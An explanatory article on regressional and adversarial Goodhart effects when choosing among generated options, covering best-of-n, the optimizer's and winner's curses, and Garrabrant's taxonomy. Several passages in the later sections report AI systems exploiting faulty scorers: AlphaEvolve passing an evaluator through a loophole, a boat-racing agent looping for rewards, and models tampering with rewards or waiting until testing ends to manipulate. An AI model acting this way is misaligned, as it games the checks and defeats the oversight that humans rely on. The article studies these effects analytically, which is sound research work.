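# Regressional and adversarial Goodhart effects in selecting among generated options

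## Choosing among many generated options by a measured score

When attempts are easy to produce but vary in quality, a common approach is to generate many, measure each one, and keep the one that scores highest. Programmers do this when they have a language model write dozens of versions of a function and keep one that passes the tests. Publishers do it when they try several headlines on readers and run the one that draws the most clicks. The method often works well, but the winner's score usually overstates its quality, partly because the winner was chosen for having the highest score.

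Suppose a firm has a language model write 100 versions of a web page for its service. The firm shows each version to some visitors, records the share who click through to the sign-up form, and publishes the version with the highest click rate. The model is the generator, and each version is an option. The goal is customers who stay, which the firm cannot observe during the test because nobody yet knows who will still be paying next year. The click rate is the metric, the measured score that the firm uses in place of the goal. The overstatement is the selected option's score minus its true value, in the same units. If the winning page's click rate leads the firm to expect 500 lasting customers and 300 stay, the overstatement is 200 customers.

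*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the same arrangement in general terms. A decision-maker has a goal that assigns a value to every possible state of affairs but lacks the information to act on it, and so acts on a metric instead. In the simplest case, the decision-maker allows only states that score above a threshold. This creates selection pressure, which is how strongly the score determines what the decision-maker keeps. The pressure rises with the number of options tried, the steps of search or the score reached, so a firm that publishes the best of 100 pages applies more of it than a firm that publishes the better of two.

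### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they use it to guide decisions. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was an adviser at the Bank of England when he presented a paper at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, that paper contains the first reference to the law. Goodhart originally wrote that a pattern found in past data tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

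The regularity that Goodhart had in mind was a stable relation between the amount of money in the economy, incomes and interest rates, which he and colleagues at the Bank had found around 1970. In *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997), he recalls the law as a "jocular footnote" to an awkward episode. The Bank used the finding as one argument for lifting its direct limits on lending, because if the relation held, interest rates alone could keep money growth in check. The limits ended in 1971, and within a couple of years the relation had broken down for broad money, the Bank's preferred guide. Critics blamed lax policy. Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to the banks, which were now free to compete for deposits and offered such high rates that some borrowers could deposit the money they had just borrowed, arguably at a profit. The relation for a narrower measure of money stayed stable. Goodhart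 noticed that in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, the relation that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure that the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

The monetary policy case behind Goodhart's law did not involve generating a hundred options and keeping the best. The law has since been applied so widely that Manheim and Garrabrant find its meaning ambiguous and split it into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms. Its core idea still applies to the web page, because a score that is a fair guide to value across ordinary options can be a poor guide to the value of an option picked for its score.

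### Four ways of selecting by score

The firm's test is an instance of best-of-n, in which the chooser generates n options independently and keeps the one with the highest score. With language models, the scorer is often a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people will prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes best-of-n as using the reward model to rerank finished answers without training the generator. The same procedure can steer a robot. In experiments reported in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a control model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, a physics simulator predicted the outcome of each, and the robot carried out the top-scoring sequence for five control steps before the next batch. Within a batch, later options do not depend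 on earlier scores, so the third web page's score had no effect on the text of the eightieth.

Newsrooms used best-of-n selection on human-written headlines well before language models could write passable ones. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) presents the records of 32,487 experiments that the American site Upworthy ran between January 2013 and April 2015. Writers produced several packages of headline and image for one article, about five on average. The site showed them to visitors at random and counted clicks. An editor then chose one to publish, usually the one that had done best.

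Resampling replaces the ranking with a pass mark, so the chooser draws options one at a time and stops at the first that passes a test. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this for computer programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. The usual test for a program is a set of unit tests, which are small checks that the code returns the right output for given inputs. The result of one attempt determines whether another is made, but doesn't affect what the next one contains. Resampling and best-of-n are therefore both blind selection, meaning a choice among options that the generator produced without regard to earlier scores.

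Selection by a test can go wrong even when the generator is blind to the test. A proof checker accepts no false proofs, so a chooser that relies on one can safely draw any number of candidates. Unit tests cover only some inputs, and a wrong program can pass them. Stroebl and colleagues took programs that had passed the standard tests of two coding benchmarks and ran them against much larger hidden sets of tests. Programs from weaker models failed the larger sets more often. For some weak models, even unlimited attempts could not match the accuracy of a strong model's single try. When the researchers also counted a penalty for each wrong program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and on a hard problem the program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong.

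In an evolutionary loop, the options are not independent, because later ones depend on earlier scores at every step. This makes the loop a directed search. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applies one such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, to 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve starts from a few simple programs and scores them with an automatic evaluator. It then gives some of the better-scoring ones to a language model, which writes variations. The evaluator scores those, and the best become the material for the next round. When the researchers wanted good constructions, they used a mode in which each new program had to improve on the best construction found so far. Upworthy's editors did something similar by hand when a test disappointed them, adjusting the packages and running another test.

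The system matched the best known results on most of the 67 problems and beat them on several. The researchers also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search found loopholes in the evaluator. For example, some problems required a function to be positive everywhere, but the evaluator checked only a finite set of points, so a function could pass and still be negative between those points.

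The remaining method trains the generator on the score. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta did this for advertising text in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. They first trained a reward model on past ads that differed only in wording, using click rates to judge which wording had done better. They then trained a language model, AdLlama, to write text that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty on length because the model otherwise drifted towards overlong ads. In a ten-week trial with nearly 35,000 advertisers, those who had AdLlama got click rates 6.7% higher than those who had a model trained to imitate curated examples. This method extends the influence of earlier scores furthest, since it shapes every later option, including ads for products that were not part of the training.

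Training a model on the option that was selected is a small change that turns blind selection into directed search. In one of the methods that El and Zou (2025) used to train sales models in *Moloch's Bargain*, a model writes two pitches for a product, simulated customers choose between them, and the researchers train the model on the winner. Before the training step, this is best-of-n with n equal to two.

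### Why the winning page may disappoint

Suppose version 37 of the web page gets the highest score. It may well be a good page, but its score can exceed its true quality for two different reasons.

One is luck. Each version went to a limited number of visitors, and some people click more readily than others. Version 37 may have drawn a few more of the ready clickers than its rivals did. If the firm showed the same page to new visitors, the click rate would differ, and would probably be lower. This is measurement noise, which is error that would change if someone measured the same option again on fresh data. The page doesn't cause this error, so any of the hundred versions could have benefited from it.

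The other is a misleading headline. Version 37 might advertise a service as free when it is free for only a week. Visitors click, discover the price later and cancel. New visitors would click just as often, because the headline would mislead them too. This is a metric fault, an error that stays the same however often the firm measures the page, because the metric rewards something other than the goal. A page that scores well mainly because of such a fault is an exploit. The word doesn't imply intent, since a model that wrote 100 headlines aiming only for variety could easily have produced a misleading one.

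Click rates have this fault. Facebook's *News Feed FYI* (2014) reported that posts with "click-bait" headlines drew many clicks and that the feed therefore showed them to more people. When Facebook surveyed users, 80% of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article. Facebook responded by adding another signal, the time people spent reading after the click.

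Kohavi et al. (2012) describe an experiment at Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Queries per user went up by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, and Bing used both measures to judge its progress. Presumably people who could not find what they wanted searched again and clicked on more advertisements. No one was looking for this exploit, and a larger experiment would only have made the apparent gain more certain. The textbook chapter *Introduction and Motivation* describes Bing's criterion for judging experiments, which weighs revenue against signs of user satisfaction such as how often people come back.

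The evidence from trained generators is more mixed. In one of El and Zou's experiments, a version of Meta's Llama model trained on the choices and comments of simulated customers won about 56% of its sales contests against the untrained version. Human participants also preferred the trained model's text, in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the advantage was not limited to the simulation. Misrepresentation could still explain part of it, because the share of pitches that misrepresented the product, as judged by another language model, rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. This increase was small, but it occurred despite instructions to stay truthful. In the social media task, the same kind of training reduced disinformation in Llama's posts.

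Most real metrics contain both errors, and reducing one can mean accepting more of the other. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the true goal of an advertisement is purchases, but they trained on clicks because purchases are so rare that their rate is a far noisier measure. The firm with the web page faces the same choice. It could wait to count the customers who stay, which is close to what it wants, but each version would bring in so few of them that the highest score might be due to luck.

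Noise can remove most of the benefit of selection, as it did in robot experiments by Khattar and colleagues, who deliberately added both noise and metric faults to their simulator. In one condition they added random errors, typically about ten centimetres, to the predicted positions of objects. In two others they introduced a metric fault by making the simulated arm consistently respond too strongly or too weakly to commands. The robot completed 43.8% of its tasks safely without selection and 49.8% when an accurate simulator was used to choose among 75 candidates. With the random position errors, the figure was only 44.5%. The consistent faults left most of the benefit in place, at 47.8% for the arm that responded too strongly and 48.7% for the one that responded too weakly. The researchers chose the size of each error, so the results don't show whether noise is generally more harmful than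 a metric fault. The averages also hide a drop on one group of difficult tasks near simulated human hands, where the overly strong arm response cut safe completion from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75.

The firm could search harder by asking for 10,000 pages instead of 100, or by having the model revise each day's winners overnight. The error from the fault is usually said to grow faster than the error from noise as the search goes on. The firm could also show every page to ten times as many visitors, which is usually said to reduce the noise but not the fault. The definitions give some support to this claim about data, since they depend on what happens when someone measures the same page again. They leave open whether the fault outgrows the noise.

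## Regressional Goodhart: selecting random measurement error

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied how estimation errors affect decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. They assumed that every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors would average out to zero over many repetitions of the study. A client who chose an option before seeing any estimates would, on average, get its estimated value, but a client who always takes the option with the highest estimate will on average get less than that estimate, because an option is more likely to come first when its error is positive. Smith and Winkler call this shortfall the optimizer's curse.

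*Goodhart Taxonomy*, an earlier essay by Garrabrant, lists the curse as an example of regressional Goodhart. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for the difference between score and goal, so the selected option's score overstates how well it meets the goal.

### Three equally good options

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) works through Smith and Winkler's simplest example, in which three options are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate equals the true value plus an error drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one. A single error is as likely to be negative as positive, but the highest of three is negative only when all three are, which happens one time in eight. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, all of it overstatement because the option is worth zero. The overstatement grows in proportion to the standard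 deviation of the errors. If the profit forecasts for three equally good projects have errors with a standard deviation of $1 million, the project with the best forecast will fall short of it by about $850,000 on average.

The curse doesn't depend on normal distributions. Ben-Haim gives a short proof that with unbiased estimates, the winner's average overstatement is never negative. The winner's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher, so its overstatement is always at least as large. The best option's overstatement averages zero because it wasn't selected for its estimate, so the winner's can't average less than zero.

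Equal true values are the hardest case, because even perfect estimates could not separate the options. When true values differ, the best option is often chosen because it is better, and the overstatement is smaller. Smith and Winkler showed this by simulating three options with evenly spaced true values and widening the gaps, but an error in the simulation made the overstatement shrink much too quickly in the published figure. Their correction (Smith and Winkler 2007) gives an expected overstatement of 0.54 standard deviations of the estimation error, instead of 0.22, when the gaps are one standard deviation, and 0.21 instead of 0.05 when the gaps are two. With gaps of one standard deviation, the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time, so a procedure that usually picks correctly can still overstate the value of its pick by half a standard deviation.

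Errors that all the options share do less damage because they don't affect which option wins. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, always by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chooser picks an overestimated option. If the errors always match, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time and is right on average. Similarly, a holiday week that raised the click rate of all 100 web pages equally would inflate every score without increasing the winner's lead.

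### How the error grows with the number of options

With ten equally good options, the expected overstatement rises to 1.54 standard deviations. The same calculation works for any number of options, n. The highest of n independent draws falls below a given level only if all n draws do, so the probability of this is the single-draw probability raised to the nth power. Averaging over the resulting distribution gives the expected maximum.

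| Options tried (n) | Expected highest error, in standard deviations | √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

The right-hand column is a common approximation, in which ln is the natural logarithm. Far out in a normal distribution, the chance that a draw exceeds x standard deviations shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2). The highest of n draws tends to lie near the level that one draw in n exceeds, and setting e^(−x²/2) equal to 1/n gives x = √(2 ln n). The approximation is somewhat too high, but it shows how slowly the expected highest error grows with n. Going from a thousand options to a million takes a thousand times as much work but makes that error only 1.5 times as large.

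### Dividing the winner's score between merit and luck

Real options differ in value, so a high score is usually part merit and part luck. The standard model is a simple sum:

metric = goal + noise

The goal and the noise are independent, and both follow normal distributions across the options. For convenience, we measure everything relative to the average option, so an average page scores zero.

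How much of a given score is error depends on the two variances, a variance being the square of a standard deviation. Suppose that the goal and the noise have the same variance. They are then interchangeable, and someone who knows only their sum has no reason to credit one with more of it than the other, so each contributes half on average. Now suppose that the goal has three times the variance of the noise. The goal then behaves like the sum of three independent pieces, each with the same variance as the noise. The score consists of four interchangeable pieces, each contributing a quarter on average, and only one of them is noise. The general rule is:

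expected error = score × noise variance ÷ (goal variance + noise variance)

The rest of the score is the expected true value. This rule holds for any score, including the winner's.

If 1,000 options have true values and independent measurement errors that each have a standard deviation of one, their scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, because the variances add. The highest score averages 3.24 of these standard deviations above the mean, or about 4.58, and half of that, 2.29, is error. Someone who treats the score as the true value will expect twice what the option delivers. A true value of 2.29 is still higher than almost 99% of the pool, although the best option's true value averages 3.24.

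Error makes up half of the winner's score on average, however many options are generated. The winner's average score is 2.18 with ten options and 6.88 with a million. Its true value grows as fast as the overstatement, so under this model generating more options is always better if it takes no extra resources.

Repeated measurement does reduce the share of the winning score that is due to error. Suppose the chooser measures each of the 1,000 options nine times and ranks them by their averages. Averaging nine independent errors divides the noise variance by nine. The best average score is now about 3.42. Noise accounts for a tenth of the variance in the averages, so the expected error in the winning score is about 0.34, and the expected true value is 3.08. The winning score is lower than before, but the winner's expected true value is higher.

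Nine measurements cut the error by a factor of almost seven in this example. The factor would be only three if all the options were equally good, because the whole winning score would be error and would shrink in proportion to the standard deviation of the noise. If the options differed by much more than the noise, the factor would be close to nine.

The division of the score works for any independent, normally distributed gap between score and goal, whether or not the gap comes from measurement error. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*'s example, height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably not play as well as the best player, who is 6'3". The heights in this example are accurate, so measuring them nine times would not help.

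### Why the highest score is still the best choice

In the normal model, the expected true value is a fixed share of the score, so an option with a higher score always has a higher expected value. *Goodhart Taxonomy* therefore advises taking the option with the highest score when regressional Goodhart is the only problem, and calls it by far the most benign of the four Goodhart effects. *The optimizer's curse*, a 2026 post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, makes the same point about decisions in general, saying that the optimizer chooses sensibly but is too optimistic about the result.

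In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) measure regret separately from overstatement. Regret is the true value of the best option minus the true value of the one chosen. In the example with 1,000 options and one measurement each, the overstatement is 2.29 and the regret is 0.95. Berman and colleagues simulated experiments with two options to compare several ways of choosing a winner and estimating its value. When the options differed, ranking them by their raw averages gave the lowest regret but often predicted the winner's performance poorly. For small and medium differences, the researchers recommend choosing the winner on one part of the data and estimating its value on another. This makes the choice somewhat less accurate, since each choice uses only part of the data.

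An inflated estimate can still cause a bad decision when someone uses it for another purpose. Berman and colleagues mention a company that already uses a well-tested version and must decide whether the winner's improvement is large enough to cover the cost of switching. If the improvement is overstated, the company may switch when it shouldn't.

### A hundred identical web pages

Suppose that every visitor has a 2% chance of clicking, whichever of the firm's 100 web pages they see. To isolate the noise, let the true click rate stand in for the goal, so that all the pages are equally good. The firm shows each page to 10,000 visitors, so a page gets 200 clicks on average, with a standard deviation of 14 clicks, or 0.14 percentage points in click rate.

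The highest of 100 such rates lies about 2.51 standard deviations, or 0.35 percentage points, above the average. The winning page will have a measured click rate of about 2.35%, and its apparent improvement of nearly 18% is entirely luck. A page picked in advance would do this well less than 1% of the time, so an analyst who ignored the other 99 pages would take the result as strong evidence that the winner was unusually good.

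With four times as many visitors, 40,000 per page, the standard deviation halves to 0.07 points and the winner's measured rate falls to about 2.18%. Because the pages are identical, the overstatement also halves. The firm loses nothing by its choice in either case, but if it budgeted for the measured rate, it will get fewer clicks next month than it planned for.

If the pages do differ, extra visitors also lead to a better choice. Suppose the true click rates vary around 2% with a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points, equal to the noise at 10,000 visitors per page. With that many visitors, the winner has a measured rate of about 2.50% and a true rate of about 2.25%. With 40,000 visitors per page, the measured rate is about 2.39% and the true rate about 2.31%. A firm that compared the two tests by their winners' measured rates would prefer the smaller test and publish a slightly worse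 page.

If the firm has only a million visitors, enough to test 100 pages on 10,000 each, it could instead test 25 pages on 40,000 each. The winner's true click rate would be practically the same, about 2.25%, because the more accurate measurement makes up for having fewer pages to choose from. The winner's measured rate would overstate its true rate by only 0.06 percentage points, down from 0.25.

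### The winner's curse in online experiments

Internet companies constantly run experiments of this kind, called A/B tests, in which they assign users at random to different versions of a product and compare the results. Researchers in this field usually call the effect the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the lowest bidder for a contract has often underestimated the cost of the work. A company that launches only the features with clearly positive test results, and then adds up the measured gains, will overstate their combined effect. Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, studied this problem at the home-rental company Airbnb and proposed a way to correct the total.

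The curse is hard to measure because nobody knows the true effects. Deng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, got around this by randomly splitting the users in each experiment into two halves, as if the company had run it twice. They took 1,026 experiments by one product team and kept the 168 in which the first half showed an effect with a p-value below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce such a large effect less than one time in ten. In the second half, which had played no part in the selection, the effects were systematically closer to zero. The shrinkage was greater in experiments with sample sizes below 20 million, so even very large tests had enough noise for selection to matter.

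The researchers also checked the 95% confidence intervals, which are ranges that should contain the true effect 95% of the time. They used the second half of the users to check the intervals for a measure of user engagement. The intervals passed in 93.4% of 519 experiments, but in only 80.9% of the 68 experiments with a p-value below 0.05. The intervals were thus much less reliable for the experiments that a company is most likely to act on.

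Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, using 167 Meta experiments that had been repeated on new users. The original estimates of relative change differed from the repeats by an average of 0.128 percentage points. Discounting the original estimates with the researchers' method reduced the difference to 0.101 points. Because the repeats are also noisy, no correction could have reduced the difference to zero, so the comparison understates the share of avoidable error that the discount removed.

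Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, show that the bias shrinks as each test includes more users, but not as the number of tests grows. A company that runs ten times as many small tests gets a more precise estimate of an inflated average. The researchers compared rules for deciding which version to launch, using 123 past tests at Netflix. When they used the same data to choose the winners and estimate their gains, the total gains came out systematically too high. One rule also looked far better than another on these estimates, but the two looked about equally good when the researchers used separate data for each step.

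The overstatement can also distort budgets. Kessler (2024) points out in *Overcoming the winner's curse* that many companies divide resources among product groups according to the measured impact of the features each group has launched. A group with noisier tests could look more productive than one whose features are just as good.

### Unequal noise and errors of other shapes

The advice to take the highest score assumes every option's score is equally noisy. Suppose the firm shows page A to 40,000 visitors and page B to 1,000, and true click rates again vary around 2% with a standard deviation of 0.14 points. Page A scores 2.3% and page B scores 2.5%. For page A, noise makes up a fifth of the total variance, so its expected true rate is 2.24%. For page B, noise makes up ten elevenths of the variance, so its expected true rate is about 2.05%. Page A is therefore the better choice, despite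 its lower score.

In a large pool, options with noisy scores tend to rank near the top or bottom, because chance affects their scores the most. The chooser can correct for this by calculating the variance ratio separately for each option and ranking by expected true value, which is a form of shrinkage. This requires knowing how noisy each score is, which is easy when the noise depends on the number of visitors and harder when some options are inherently less predictable than others.

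The constant split between merit and luck is a special property of normal distributions. In the experiments that Deng and colleagues studied, the largest measured effects needed proportionally less correction than the moderate ones. They attribute this to heavy tails in the true effects, meaning that very large values are more common than a normal distribution allows. In a mature product, most changes do almost nothing but a few are breakthroughs, so a very large measured effect is more likely to come from a breakthrough than from extreme luck. Mudd and colleagues found the same pattern at Meta, where a uniform discount reduced the estimates for the strongest winners too much.

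The shape of the error distribution matters just as much. If errors cannot exceed some limit, neither can the overstatement, however many options the firm tries. If the errors have heavier tails than the true values, a very high score may indicate an extreme error, and the highest-scoring option may no longer be the best choice.

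## What makes a Goodhart effect adversarial

Luck can inflate a winning score, and so can deliberate deception, such as a job applicant inventing past experience. An automatic search that finds a bug in its own scoring program by chance is harder to classify, because the result looks like cheating but the search has no intent to cheat. Researchers disagree about whether to call such a search adversarial, so the claim that adversarial effects grow faster than regressional ones could refer to quite different cases.

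### Garrabrant's four types

Garrabrant introduced the term "adversarial Goodhart" in his 2017 post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which sorts the ways a metric can fail into four types. In regressional Goodhart, tall recruits play basketball less well than their height suggests. In extremal Goodhart, selection moves to options unlike those on which people had checked the metric. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play at all. In causal Goodhart, the chooser acts on something that is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, like a person who takes up basketball to get taller because players are tall. In adversarial Goodhart, somebody else exploits the metric, as when aspiring professional players lie about their height.

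Manheim and Garrabrant made the definitions more precise a year later. They define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimization causes the statistical relation between goal and metric to collapse. The effect is extremal when selection pushes towards a region where the old relation no longer holds. People may have learned a simplified version of the relation from ordinary cases, or the relation itself may change beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. The effect is adversarial when an agent whose goals differ from the chooser's causes the collapse.

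Extremal failure can occur without an agent. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a geometric example in which the options are points in a disc, with the metric on the horizontal axis and the goal on the vertical axis, both zero at the centre. The two are correlated, so most points cluster along the diagonal from lower left to upper right. Among a few dozen points, the one with the highest metric will probably lie towards the upper right and do well on the goal too. Among a vast number of points, the limits on what is possible matter more than the correlation, and the point with the highest metric will lie close to the disc's rightmost point, where the goal is near zero.

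In an adversarial Goodhart effect, the agent may act on its own initiative, knowing how the chooser will select, or it may respond to a reward the chooser offers for raising the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant call the result of such a reward a cobra effect, after a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. In both cases the agent has its own aims, whereas a search that finds faults in the metric without having aims falls under extremal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolutionary selection simply as another form of selection pressure.

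### How a supplier can hijack a buyer's metric

For the agent that acts on its own initiative, Manheim and Garrabrant give a short model. They write of a regulator and an agent, but a buyer and a supplier fit equally well:

buyer's metric = buyer's goal + X

supplier's metric = supplier's goal × X

X is the amount by which the buyer's metric overrates an option. After learning the buyer's metric, the supplier picks its own and uses it to decide which options to offer.

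Suppose a supplier can make eight versions of a machine part. Each is worth 4 or 6 to the buyer, who cannot observe its value directly. The buyer's test overrates half the versions by 1, say because they have a shinier finish, and underrates the rest by 1. Each version earns the supplier a profit of 1 or 3.

| Value to buyer | X | Buyer's score | Supplier's profit | Supplier's metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
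| 4 | −1 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| 6 | −1 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| 6 | −1 | 5 | 3 | −3 |
| 4 | +1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | +1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | +1 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | +1 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

Across all eight versions, the supplier's profit and its metric are uncorrelated, since the metric averages zero at either level of profit. If the buyer accepts any version that scores at least 5, six versions pass, and the supplier's metric averages 0.33 at the lower profit and 1 at the higher. If the buyer requires a score of 7, the averages are 1 and 3, and the correlation is perfect. The buyer's selection creates the correlation because high scores are more common where X is positive, and there a larger profit means a larger supplier's metric.

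The supplier exploits this by offering only the two versions that score highest on its own metric. With a pass mark of 5, the buyer accepts both. The supplier's average profit per accepted version is 3, compared with 2 if it had offered all eight. The buyer's average value drops from 5.33 to 5, the same as if it had accepted all eight versions without a test. The test no longer separates good versions from bad ones, because the supplier has held back every version that could fail.

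The supplier's profit and the buyer's metric start out uncorrelated only if X averages zero. Manheim and Garrabrant allow X any mean, but if the metric were too high for the typical version, the two would be correlated before the buyer chose anything. The hijacking also requires the supplier to know X in advance. A shiny finish is a metric fault because it stays with the part, whereas the supplier could not select beforehand for a random fluctuation during the buyer's test.

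### Objections to the taxonomy

A 2019 post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, makes three complaints, including that "adversarial" covers too much to be useful and that it refers to agents while the other types are statistical, which makes it hard to show that the types don't overlap and leave nothing out. The author has softened on both points, allowing that the mixed definitions may be the best anyone can do and that "adversarial" is a good category that needs subdividing. The post raises the question, for example, of whether executives who inflate reported earnings belong in the same subcategory as a machine that tampers with its own reward signal.

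The author still objects to the word "regressional". Goodhart described a regularity that collapses under pressure, but the regularity in the basketball example holds. Seven-foot people still play better on average than shorter ones, and height predicts ability as well at the top of the range as lower down. The author would reserve Goodhart's name for failures that go beyond the ordinary error of an imperfect correlation.

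Whether there is a collapse depends on whether one looks at the correlation between metric and goal or at the result on the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses a normally distributed goal and error as the pass mark rises. Among the options that pass, the correlation falls towards zero, so the score becomes less useful for ranking them. But their expected value on the goal keeps rising if the goal varies more than the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their own categories don't match what Goodhart originally discussed.

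The use of these terms has also drifted. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) defines regressional Goodhart as a correlation that holds on the training examples but degrades under optimization. Its example is a coding agent that optimizes for speed so heavily that its code becomes impossible to maintain. This example is closer to extremal Goodhart under the original definitions.

The complaint about agents has some merit. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, another 2019 post, tries to match each kind of AI design problem to one of the four types. It classifies a program that plays a boat-racing game by circling to hit the same reward blocks, instead of following the course, as a case of extremal Goodhart. It doesn't match adversarial Goodhart to any one kind of problem, because an adversary can exploit any difference between goal and metric. Manheim came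 to a similar view. Replying to the complaints, he wrote that every failure involving several agents is a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On this view, "adversarial" refers to who caused a failure, while the other three labels describe how the metric failed, so one failure can be both adversarial and extremal.

Mateusz proposes a rival typology in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, which treats adversarial Goodhart as one way conditions can change between when people learn a relation and when they rely on it, rather than as a separate category. But the post warns that a chooser who prepares for random noise will probably fail if an opponent has selected the noise.

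### The case for each usage

The history of Goodhart's law favours the narrow sense, in which adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with other aims. The banks that competed for deposits in the 1970s had their own aims, and *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls the adversarial type the main mechanism behind the original law. Majka and El-Mhamdi summarise a model that Goodhart later co-wrote, in which an agent seeking a more favourable decision manipulates the data that a regulator uses for a prediction.

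Agents can also delay their manipulation, which a plain search cannot do. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an adversary has a reason to wait until testing is over. When a search only maximizes a score, its exploits show up as soon as they raise the score. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim describes regressional and extremal effects as mistakes of over-optimization that people can understand and address beforehand, which is harder to assume when an opponent can study the precautions.

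There are different grounds for the broad sense, in which any directed search that homes in on metric faults counts as adversarial. The metric overstates an exploit's value by the same amount whether or not anyone intended the exploit. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) argues that incentives or selection based on an imperfect metric always create a pressure that tends to make the metric worse. It develops the argument for neuroscience, economics and ecology, and in some of these settings nobody is scheming. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) makes a related point about AI systems that carry out research. The part that scores results is the most exposed to gaming because the system optimizes it directly.

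The failure can occur even in a model with no noise and no opponent. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth supposes that the goal is the sum of happiness and beauty, that limited resources force a trade-off between them, and that the metric counts only happiness. A search that starts from 3 units of each and maximizes the metric ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. The score rises from 3 to 4.25 while the true value falls from 6 to 4.25. If the search starts from 2 units of each, it reaches the same end point, but the true value rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25. Maximizing a faulty metric can therefore still leave the chooser better off.

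### Four hard cases

A simple evolutionary algorithm can drift towards loopholes in its evaluator, as AlphaEvolve's search did. The algorithm has no aims, so this drift is extremal rather than adversarial Goodhart under the narrow definition. It is adversarial under the broad definition, because each round starts from the candidates that the faulty evaluator scored well in the previous round.

In the narrow sense, whether a language model trained on a score shows adversarial Goodhart depends on whether it has acquired a goal of its own and produces high-scoring answers to serve it, which is hard to observe. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains the same outputs as extremal Goodhart, in which strong optimization pushes the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's own training data. Demski and Garrabrant expect models to become adversaries in this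 way only once optimization is powerful, and Gao and colleagues considered the models in their 2022 experiments too weak for adversarial effects. In the broad sense, both cases are adversarial, because training responds to the score and moves the model towards whatever the evaluator overrates.

Both usages count the supplier who learns the buyer's metric as adversarial. Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gives an example from electricity markets in which software sets prices by known criteria. A power plant's owner can time maintenance to move prices in the owner's favour, as Enron legally did. Manheim's definition of such failures does not require malice. Braganza argues in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* that any metric used in a competition becomes a target for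 the competitors, so a buyer with several suppliers should expect some ordinary firms to exploit its metric. A supplier that knows the test can run it privately on one design after another and submit only the last, so the buyer may never see the search.

The supplier could also exploit noise. If the buyer's test gives a slightly different result each time, the supplier can keep submitting the same mediocre part until it passes. This is also adversarial in the narrow sense, because an agent with other aims causes it. But the error is unlike the one a shiny finish causes, and retesting the accepted part once would probably reveal it.

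Finally, suppose that the firm with the web page generates ten million versions at random, and one of them displays a fake virus warning that almost every visitor clicks. No agent designed the page to beat the metric, and no earlier score shaped it, so the case is not adversarial in the broad sense. In the narrow scheme, it is extremal Goodhart if the click rate lies far outside the range in which the firm had checked its metric, and regressional otherwise. Chemists can run into the same problem when they rank huge libraries of molecules by computer and some molecules rank highest because of errors in the scoring program.

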